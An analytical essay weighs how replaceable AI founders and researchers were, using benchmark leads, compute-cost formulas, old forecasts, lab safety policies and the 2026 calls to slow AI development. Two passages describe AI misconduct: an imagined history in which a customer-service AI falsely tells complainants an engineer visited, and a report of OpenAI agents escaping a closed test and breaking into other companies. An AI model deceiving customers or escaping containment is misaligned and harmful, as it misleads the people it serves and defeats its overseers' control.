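NDTV Profit's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* (2026) says Shazeer has been credited with helping Gemini close the gap on ChatGPT. By Epoch AI's scores, Google had caught up by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 and GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released five days earlier, scored 150. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says Google's reasoning models still haven't caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Either way, Google had merged its two AI laboratories more than a year before Shazeer returned, so he doesn't deserve all the credit for what followed.

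In June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was moving to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had led the work on AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). It is too soon to see the effect of either departure on Google's models.

### Meta after LeCun

LeCun's departure is the weakest of these tests. He had stopped managing Meta's research lab day to day in 2018, and he doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence. By the time he left at the end of 2025, Meta had already shifted its main effort to a new lab under Alexandr Wang.

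Meta's results did improve. In April 2025 the smaller of its two new Llama 4 models scored 131 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points behind o1, which was several months older. A year later Muse Spark scored 155, about 3 points behind OpenAI's best model. But Muse Spark came out only about three months after LeCun left, so Wang's group must have started work on it while he was still there. His absence is a less likely explanation for the improvement than new managers, new staff and more computing power.

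LeCun's scepticism may have discouraged other people at Meta from working on language models, much as Azoulay found that eminent scientists can keep newcomers out of a field. If so, the date Meta stopped following his advice would matter more than the date he left.

### What the offers of 2025 measured

AI companies pay some researchers so much that they seem to consider them hard to replace. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that such offers went to only a few senior people and weren't simply bonuses. That summer, newspapers reported that Meta had agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years.

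A company should be willing to pay up to the value a person adds over the next-best candidate, so these offers suggest that Meta didn't think the next-best candidate was an adequate substitute. But getting the same work done only slightly sooner can be worth a large sum of money.

Suppose a company spends $50 billion a year on computing, and a researcher finds a way to get 1 per cent more out of it. That is worth $500 million a year. If the compute used in AI grows fivefold each year, the rate that Globaia gives, the same 1 per cent advances the company by

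$$\frac{\ln 1.01}{\ln 5} \approx 0.006 \text{ years}$$

or a little over two days. So Deitke's pay could be a bargain for Meta even if he brought AI forward by less than a week.

Companies in a bidding war also pay to keep a researcher away from a rival. Suppose two companies are competing for a prize of $100 billion, and a researcher raises her employer's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point at the other's expense. Employing her is worth $250 million. If she would otherwise work for the rival, hiring her also avoids an equal loss, so each company should be willing to bid up to $500 million. Both figures hold even if she doesn't speed up the technology and only changes which company wins.

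Pay can also understate what someone contributes to the field. Google published its paper on the transformer, and competitors built businesses on the design without paying for it. No employer would have paid the paper's eight authors what their idea was worth to everyone else, because the employer could never have collected that value itself.

A start-up's valuation is even harder to interpret. In April 2025, investors valued Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, at $32 billion based on what he might do next, as it had no product. By then, OpenAI had released o1 after his departure and was still among the leading AI companies.

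### How quickly the lead changes hands

The same question can be asked about whole companies. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on Epoch AI's index, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. After GPT-4, the longest leads were these:

| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | September 2024 | 96 |
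| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro (OpenAI) | June 2025 | 58 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but this includes changes between models from the same lab. Globaia, which uses the same index, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4. The difference affects how replaceable a lab appears. If OpenAI had closed in September 2024, the seven-week median would suggest a delay of less than two months, but no other lab took the lead for six and a half months.

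Some lead changes were also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in score, even one within the margin of error, and says several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only clear differences.

The companies trailing the leaders aren't far behind either. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for cyber tasks, and a forum comparison of public and private tests suggested that public ones understate the gap by almost half. In another Epoch AI comparison, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

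As with the models that came after GPT-3, these gaps measure only how fast companies follow a leader, and those companies can now also train on the leader's answers. If the leading American labs had all closed in January 2026, the best remaining models would have been roughly four months behind. With nobody left to copy, their makers might have taken much longer than four months to reach the same level.

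The frequent changes of lead also come from a period when many groups were competing. From February 2024, a new model took first place about seven times a year. By the earlier estimate, without Hinton in the field in 2012, the two remaining groups would together have had only a 20 to 40 per cent chance a year of a decisive success. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because taking the lead by a point is much easier than persuading a sceptical field to change its methods, but the difference is very large.

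Hinton's career shows how much the effect of a departure depends on when it happens. He left Google in May 2023, at 75, and the company released Gemini seven months later with no obvious sign that his absence had hurt its work. The field would have suffered far more if it had lost him in 1995, before he had trained most of his students.

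## Whether computing power would have set the pace anyway

The lead changes hands so often partly because the labs all buy much the same kind of chips. Some people who think the founders were replaceable go further and argue that the price of computing determined the date of each advance to within a few years. The roboticist Hans Moravec held this view long before the AI boom, writing in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

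### From cheaper chips to someone trying

Computing became cheaper for reasons unrelated to AI. According to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the amount of computation a given sum could buy rose about a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. Businesses, armies and later video game players paid for the improvement.

The next claim is that methods able to use the extra computing win in the end. Sutton (2019) argues this in *The Bitter Lesson* from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a while. More general methods that relied on search or learning, and used far more computation, then overtook those programs. Sutton attributes this ultimately to the falling cost of computation.

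Finally, somebody has to try the method once it is cheap enough. *Timing Technology*, an essay about start-ups, describes founders as drawn to a good idea "like moths to a flame". They keep trying in case the necessary parts have just become good enough. Most fail, and the one who happens to try at the right time gets the credit, but if that person hadn't tried, the next one would have succeeded.

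This last step is the weakest. The same essay quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the virtual reality company Oculus, saying that someone could have built his headset years earlier for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention. Sutton also complains that AI researchers still haven't thoroughly learned his lesson. If he is right, a cheap experiment could go untried for years because the people with the money prefer another approach.

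By Moravec's count, general computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) throughout. Funding had shrunk and more groups shared it, so researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. Many also thought they had enough power. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that his adviser John McCarthy believed AI needed only theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". According to *Timing Technology*, the computers of that period were in fact too weak by a factor of at least a million.

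Chess programs had far more computing power than most AI programs because computer companies funded them for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, used specialised chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second) at chess. The typical AI program of 1998 had about 500 MIPS. AI researchers' computing power was doubling every year by then, and at that rate they would have needed more than 12 years to match Deep Blue.

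### Forecasts from before the boom

If hardware sets the pace, people who studied hardware should have been able to predict AI's progress. Besides Moravec, those who tried included the philosopher Nick Bostrom (*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, 1998), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Ray Kurzweil*) and DeepMind's Shane Legg (reported in Al Fin's 2009 blog post *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*).

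| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec | 1998 | 100 million MIPS in a home computer before 2030 | Roughly met |
| Bostrom | 1998 | A case for superhuman AI by about 2033 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Computers pass the Turing test in 2029 | Undecided, but chatbots already fool many people in short conversations |
| Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI around 2025–2028, with a 90% range of 2018–2036 | Undecided |

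Moravec estimated that a computer needs 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. He multiplied this by 100,000, roughly how many times larger the brain is than the retina, to get 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. Grace (2015) found that computing power cost about three times as much as his graph implied, which is close for a forecast made 18 years earlier. By her conversion, 100 million MIPS is about 43 trillion floating-point operations per second. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, which launched at $999 in 2025, can do about 56 trillion.

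But Moravec was wrong about what people would spend. He expected supercomputers to be powerful enough by about 2008, but thought AI would have to wait until that much computing power cost about $1,000, because nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what a person could do. The RTX 5080 would take nearly 180 years to train GPT-3, even at full speed. OpenAI trained it in 2020 by using thousands of chips at once. On Moravec's trends, a supercomputer would be powerful enough about 20 years before a home computer, and when AI arrived within those 20 years depended on how much someone would pay.

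Legg's record is mixed. He expected computers capable of $10^{18}$ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but no supercomputer in the standard ranking reached that speed until 2022. At the end of 2011 he predicted that within eight years one system would have learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, but nobody had built such a system by the end of 2019. However, he has long kept his main forecast of a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2028, which TIME reports he first made more than two decades ago.

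Shane Legg now gives the same odds for "minimal AGI", which could do the mental tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. He expects full AGI three to six years later, so the date has stayed the same but now applies to the easier of the two targets.

These forecasts are good evidence that hardware determines the decade in which AI advances arrive. They can't show whether OpenAI brought GPT-3 forward by two years, since even Legg's range was 18 years wide. Legg also co-founded DeepMind, so if AGI arrives when he predicted, that will be partly because of his own work.

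Shane Legg does not think that computing power is enough. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with Patel, he said that language models lacked a way to learn specific facts quickly and keep them, and that fixing this would probably require a change in design.

### The price of waiting

A simple formula turns a difference in willingness to spend into years. Suppose OpenAI spent an amount $C$ on training GPT-3, and a more cautious firm would spend only $C/k$. If the cost of getting the same result falls by a factor $g$ each year, then after $t$ years it is $C/g^t$. The cautious firm can afford the result when

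$$\frac{C}{g^t} = \frac{C}{k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

With $g = 4$, a firm willing to spend a tenth as much would be 1.7 years later, and one willing to spend a hundredth as much would be 3.3 years later.

The $4.4 million estimated earlier for GPT-3's final training run helps show which values of $k$ are realistic. A tenth of that is $440,000, a little less than Google's T5 would have cost in 2019 at the same prices. If Google had never raised its budget above T5's, $k$ would have been about 9.5, and Google could have afforded GPT-3 around the beginning of 2022. A hundredth is $44,000, which seems more like a university group's budget than a large company's.

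The value of $g$ is less certain. It is the product of how much more calculation a dollar buys each year and how much less calculation a given result needs each year as methods improve. Moravec says computers doubled in capacity every two years for most of the period after the war, and the calculation a dollar buys on a graphics chip has since grown at roughly that rate. Chips therefore contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year to $g$.

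Estimates of how fast methods improve vary much more. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put AGI in the 2050s. Cotra assumed that methods would become about 1.3 times more efficient each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 3.0 times. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, but she assumed slower progress for more general AI. The fast end of Ho and colleagues' range for language models is equivalent to a factor of 5.3 a year.

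| Source for progress in methods | Methods, per year | $g$ with chips at 1.4 | Delay if $k = 10$ | Delay if $k = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.8 years | 7.6 years |
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| Epoch AI | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |

Epoch AI's figure is probably the best for GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten points out that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little left to improve, and that methods have improved faster on harder tasks. Epoch AI also gives a larger figure, 10.7, for yearly growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better methods. That figure includes growth in spending, so using it as $g$ would make the delay look too short.

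A firm with a small budget might not get the full benefit, though. Without the extra advantage that transformers have at large scale, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for are at most about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, $g$ is about 2.1 and a tenfold difference means a delay of about three years.

But even cautious firms eventually raise their budgets. If the firm doubled its spending every year while $g$ stayed at 4, a tenfold gap would close in $\ln 10/\ln 8$, or about 1.1 years. The formula also gives only the date when the firm could afford the experiment, and the delay would be longer if its managers didn't believe the experiment would work.

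### If the labs also lowered the price

The main objection is that $g$ depends on who works in the field. Better methods come from researchers, and many of them entered the field because the labs could pay them well and had shown that AI worked. Without those researchers, the cost of matching GPT-3 would have fallen more slowly.

Moravec's account of the chip industry implies that chips improve partly because people want to buy them. He describes how engineers in the mid-1970s worried that chips were about to stop improving. Solutions had existed in research laboratories for years, and companies put enormous resources into them once the need became acute. Moravec saw this as a reason to expect the trend to continue: "Where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way."

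Suppose that without the labs, methods had improved only as fast as chips, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Then $g$ would be 2, and both delays would double:

| | $g = 4$ | $g = 2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious firm spends a tenth as much | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| Cautious firm spends a hundredth as much | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

For GPT-3 alone, $g = 2$ is probably too low. If OpenAI had decided not to build it in 2020, Google's researchers would still have been improving the transformer, and Nvidia would still have been selling chips to gamers and data centres. A value of 3 or more seems more likely, which gives a delay of about two years or less for a tenfold difference. The objection matters more for the founders' combined effect over a decade, because removing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic together would have taken away far more of the money and people.

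Cotra's forecast depends heavily on this rate. When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of her model, the date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. This objection applies to any attempt to extend the GPT-3 example to AGI, but not to the example itself, because the compute needed for GPT-3 is known.

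### Why a late start might lead to a smaller delay

Even if OpenAI brought GPT-3 forward by two years, it may have brought AGI forward by less. Chips and methods would have kept improving while the other labs hesitated, so whoever started later could have scaled up faster.

Suppose that $g$ is 4, and that once a lab starts scaling language models, its spending on the largest one grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows tenfold a year, close to Epoch AI's figure. Now suppose that scaling starts two years later, with the same first budget. On any later date the lab is spending $2.5^2$, or 6.25, times less than it would have been, but its chips and methods are just as good. It is therefore behind by

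$$\frac{\ln 6.25}{\ln 10} \approx 0.8 \text{ years}$$

So starting two years later delays everything afterwards by less than ten months. If spending reached a limit before AGI arrived, such as the most investors could raise, the late starter would eventually catch up completely.

The late start would also be more abrupt, because the first large model would have 16 times as much effective compute as GPT-3 for the same budget. The public and AI safety researchers would never have had a model as weak as GPT-3 to learn from.

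The objection about $g$ applies here too. If chips and methods had improved only twofold a year during the two years of waiting, the late starter would be behind by another factor of four, for a total factor of 25. The delay would then be 1.4 years, and most of the time that OpenAI gained in 2020 would remain when AGI arrived.

### Whether early GPT models were good for safety

Some people have concluded from this that OpenAI did the world a favour. One participant in a forum discussion of Amodei and his colleagues agreed that GPT-3 had brought AI forward, but thought that "the sooner they came out the better". The participant argued that without the labs, somebody would have scaled language models later, with better chips, and progress would then have been much faster. The leading companies might also have cared less about the dangers. Christiano's defence of RLHF relied on a similar argument.

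In the example with a two-year difference, starting early with $g$ fixed at 4 brings AGI forward by 0.8 years but gives people 1.2 more years between the first large language model and AGI. If the early start also made chips and methods improve faster, AGI comes 1.4 years sooner and people get only 0.6 more years.

Which is better depends partly on what kind of safety research is useful. The participant who welcomed the early models thought researchers could make AI safe only by working with systems like the ones they were worried about, so a year with a real language model would be more useful than a year without one. Someone who expects the solution to come from theory would prefer a later date for AGI, because theorists can work without the models.

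Another participant repeated the objection that the race after ChatGPT had itself increased investment in chips. The first participant accepted that AI chips were further along as a result, but still thought an earlier start meant slower progress later. Neither had a model of how large the effect was, and the one who raised it said so.

The reply is much stronger against ChatGPT than against GPT-3. GPT-3 needed few chips by later standards, and for more than two years its users were mostly researchers and software developers. That gave people time to study large language models while adding little to the demand for chips. ChatGPT brought in customers, and the largest companies then began buying far more chips to serve them and to train the next models. If using up an overhang early is good for safety, the case for doing so is strongest with a model that researchers can study before anyone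 turns it into a popular product.

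## Whether founders shaped what kind of AI was built

If cheaper computing would have led to large language models within a few years anyway, the founders may have mainly affected what kind of AI was built. They decided who would own the technology, how much to spend on making it safe and what to publish. These choices could matter more than when the models arrived, but only if they last.

### When a change of direction outweighs a head start

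Beckstead's examples of the two kinds of effect include the light bulb and the American constitution. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have invented it later, and people today would have much the same light bulbs. A different group of men would have written a different constitution, and Americans might still be living under it, because a constitution is hard to change once laws and institutions depend on it. *Past and future trajectory changes* counts a change of direction only if it is "sticky" in this way.

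Ord's framework shows why it matters whether a founder's influence lasts. Ord calls a permanent improvement of size $\delta v$ in how well humanity is doing a gain. It is worth $\delta v\,\tau$, where $\tau$ is the length of humanity's future. The value of an advancement, which brings all progress forward, doesn't grow with $\tau$. Suppose, on an invented scale, that a year is worth 1 today, that later years level off at 10, and that something outside human control fixes the end date. Bringing all progress forward by three years is then worth $(10 - 1) \times 3 = 27$. An improvement of 0.1 a year is worth more than that if it lasts longer than 270 years, but only 1 if competitors undo it after ten. Ord isn't sure that gains are common.

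In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes making the average year better from making sure humanity survives to have more years. A founder who makes a disaster less likely helps humanity survive, while one who changes who controls AI may make the average year better. For anyone who expects the future to be worthless or worse by default, improving the average year is more important than survival.

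### What labs with other founders did

Several features of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might come from their founders. If labs with other founders have the same features, competition or the technology is a more likely explanation. The best comparisons are Musk's xAI, Meta, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023.

| Feature | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
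| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI as the stated goal | From the start | From the start | From about 2024 | From the start |
| In-house safety research | Large teams | Little published | Some, mostly on misuse | Little published |
| Published safety policy | 2023–24 | 2025 | 2025 | Nothing similar by late 2025 |
| Ownership | Ethics board, nonprofit control or a trust | Benefit corporation until 2024 | Listed company that Zuckerberg controls | Liang and his hedge fund |
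| Openness | Best models closed | Released some older models | Released its Llama models | Releases its models and detailed papers |
| Science | AlphaFold | A stated aim | Protein model; team later cut | Mainly mathematics and code |

The goal of building AGI depended least on particular founders, since Vicarious adopted it independently in 2010. The other three labs took it up publicly after ChatGPT, so their adoption is evidence only that the goal spread.

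Safety research depended more on particular people. Meta and xAI had plenty of money but published much less than the three older labs on how to control systems smarter than people. Such research also did not need a lab founded for the purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) mentions that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016. He and Olah were then researchers at Google Brain, where they helped write one of the field's first research agendas. They later took this interest to OpenAI and Anthropic.

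But a worried founder doesn't always produce a careful lab. Musk helped found two of these labs and feared AI throughout. In 2015 he agreed that OpenAI should be a nonprofit. In 2023 he registered xAI as a benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh the public good as well as profit, but xAI had dropped that status by May 2024. In July 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, which xAI published the following month. Musk was a founder of both labs, so the difference between them must have had other causes, such as his colleagues and how late xAI started.

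The best evidence of influence on other labs is the published safety policy, in which a company says what dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, Meta and xAI were among 16 companies that promised to publish their own, and both did so in 2025. DeepSeek was not among the 16. Anthropic was only partly responsible for the spread of these policies, because a nonprofit now called Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) had helped develop the idea, and the British government had asked companies for such policies before its summit in 2023.

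Amodei says that his "race to the top" works partly through recruiting. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He claims that Anthropic has made AI less risky this way than it would be if the company did not exist. He also admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

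Critics doubt that this is a good trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that it could set an example from second place. Recruits may also name the practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Rivals can copy a policy in form only, and thezvi can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game.

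A lab's openness seems to depend more on its market position than on its founders' ideals. OpenAI's founders chose its name to advertise openness, but in January 2016, a few weeks after the launch, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the lab should become less open as it got closer to AGI. Musk agreed. Meta and DeepSeek, which gave their models away, were trying to catch up and did not depend on selling access to them.

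The focus on science is easier to trace to one person, Demis Hassabis. He had wanted to use AI for science since before DeepMind had any products, and he kept AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein structures, going inside Google, whose main business is advertising. Meta, which also sells advertising, built a similar program and published more than 600 million predicted structures in 2022, but disbanded the team the following year while cutting costs.

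None of these founders changed the fact that private companies build AI. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Dorothy Lund of Columbia Law School called the Musk trial a "funny microcosm" of a moment when people like Musk and Altman, rather than governments, run the development of such an important technology. Every lab in the table is privately run.

### An imagined history without the three labs

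A writer on a forum for effective altruists imagined a world in which nobody took AGI seriously. Yudkowsky never speaks to Hassabis or Altman, Hinton never worries about AGI, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet still happens, but companies buy chips for AI years later than they really did. Google Brain, Microsoft and some Chinese labs carry on the research and sell language models as a dull cloud service. The public notices the models in 2025, when they take over help desks and back offices.

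In this scenario, hardly anyone pays for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so models still crudely imitate their training data. A telephone company's program learns to close complaints by telling customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and the industry responds to such incidents by adding more monitoring screens. Large firms then learn from hobbyists that scaling works. By early 2027 they are quietly spending billions of dollars on models built with that year's chips, and using them to run their own businesses. By the time safety seems urgent, people have handed much of logistics and finance to programs they can't control.

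The writer warns that the story is not evidence. It is a reply to people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for starting the labs and assume the world would otherwise have had more time and used it to prepare. The writer considers that assumption just as fictional as the story.

The slow start is plausible, since the estimates so far put a model like GPT-3 two to four years later without OpenAI, and a public chatbot later still. If anything, 2025 is early. The fast finish is harder to justify. By the formula for late starters, beginning to scale three years late would still delay AGI by 1.2 to 2.1 years. The writer avoids this delay by assuming better luck in chipmaking. In this account, ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines for printing the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to several others, so chips are plentiful when the firms want them. Removing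 three AI labs wouldn't make such licensing more likely, and weaker demand for AI chips would probably have slowed the chip industry.

The story also assumes that the worry would have disappeared along with the labs, but the worry had other sources. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good wrote about losing control of intelligent machines in the 1960s, before Yudkowsky was born. Hinton became alarmed around 2023, largely because of what language models could do. Somebody would probably have raised the subject again once chatbots worked, though there might have been fewer trained researchers ready to help.

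On the opposing view, the delay would have been more valuable than anything the labs did for safety. In Ord's framework, if humanity will bring about its own end, moving everything later gives people extra years as good as today's. But it also exposes them to other dangers for longer. If the chance of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, is 0.1 per cent a year, a two-year delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. Starting from 10 per cent, two years of preparation would offset the added risk if it lowered that figure to 9.8 per cent.

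This leaves out the medicines and other benefits that people would have had to wait for. It also assumes that somebody uses the extra time, and in the quiet history nobody does. Even a small academic field might have been enough to justify the delay.

### Promises under competition

A founder's choice changes the direction of AI only if rivals and investors don't undo it. DeepMind's founders tried several times to arrange independent oversight. The ethics board they had demanded from Google met in August 2015, with Musk as host, and seems never to have met again. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. A panel of outsiders reviewed DeepMind's health work from 2016 until 2018, when Google took over that work. After the sale to Google, DeepMind depended on Google's money and computers, so its founders had little to bargain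 with.

The Wire's review of Mallaby's book also reports Hassabis's hope that an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would oversee the final steps to AGI. Hassabis now accepts that formal arrangements have given way to personal influence, and says he will try to be in the room where people make the decisions. That safeguard lasts only as long as he stays there, and in August 2026 he stopped running DeepMind day to day.

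OpenAI's nonprofit lasted longer. Investors in the company's October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, objected to parts of the plan, as did former employees and Musk. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, but investors' profits are no longer capped. The founders' decision in 2015 to make OpenAI a nonprofit therefore had an effect ten years later, mainly because it gave public officials the power to intervene.

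In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures were not ready for a more dangerous model. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei says that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company might seldom have such a lead. The promise did have some effect while it lasted, since other labs copied parts of the policy that contained it.

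The practice of publishing safety policies has lasted better than promises to pause, partly because California now requires the largest developers to publish one. A competitor therefore can't gain an advantage by refusing. But it can still comply with only the letter of the law, and thezvi complains that Anthropic itself wrote one document for California and kept another as its real policy.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

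On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI programs that act on their own, had escaped a closed test and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and Kaplan among the signatories. Willison also names Sutskever and Pachocki, and gives a later count of 1,324. Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

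The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). They didn't promise to slow down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, they said that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", as the Chicago model of the race would predict.

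In September Amodei asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, governments to help control the pace of AI development, and the United States to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators that access, and OpenAI soon did the same. But the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China would not.

Some people doubted that the labs were sincere. Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic that month, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about the problem himself.

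### What the labs did next

Altman did do something. After the break-in OpenAI stopped part of its training for about two weeks, and in August it restricted its most capable models, the Astra class, to more secure computers. In the following week their share of OpenAI's graphics chips fell sharply. According to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2 per cent and made up about 85 per cent of the reduction. For both figures to be true, the other models must have had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra to begin with:

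$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.592}{0.172} \approx 2.9$$

OpenAI's total use therefore fell by only about 2 per cent. It slowed down its most dangerous work and did more of everything else.

In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain that they have to make such decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. They propose limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before it crosses each new threshold. They would measure progress mainly by perplexity, which is $e^L$ for a model with loss $L$. Under the scaling law, a model the size of GPT-2 has an estimated perplexity of about 10, and one the size of GPT-3 about 5. OpenAI has published its own figures, so rivals can more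 easily tell how far ahead it is.

Anthropic's largest concession came on 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's statement, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved to safety and related work and more than 100 other employees were following, while smaller research projects continued. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

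Outsiders have little way of checking this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Investors weren't alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

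Outside evaluators have also begun work, but according to thezvi the labs have not given them access to everything employees can see, partly to protect trade secrets. In a separate review, METR had already found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, as saying that the company removed much of the detail to avoid giving others "a roadmap" for going faster. If METR is right, Anthropic could have stopped completely for six weeks of the year and still made about 92 weeks of progress at the previous year's pace.

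Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in August to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. But the labs had no formal agreement, so they could still overtake one another. If the leading lab stops for $d$ weeks and the next lab is $b$ weeks behind and keeps going, the best available model is delayed by

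$$\min(d,\ b)$$

Amodei and Altman can each change what their own company does within days, and each has persuaded the other to copy some of it. But neither can slow the field by more than his company's lead over its nearest rival. If the leading lab stops for six weeks and a rival is two weeks behind, the frontier is delayed by two weeks and the leader loses first place. A stop by a lab that wasn't leading doesn't delay the frontier.

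This is why both men want rules that apply to everyone. Amodei has asked Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. By his estimate, American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A single wait would be shorter than that lead, but two 90-day waits could use up six months of it, and Bessent's objection would then be serious. However, Chinese labs learn partly from American models, so slowing American labs would probably slow some Chinese labs too.
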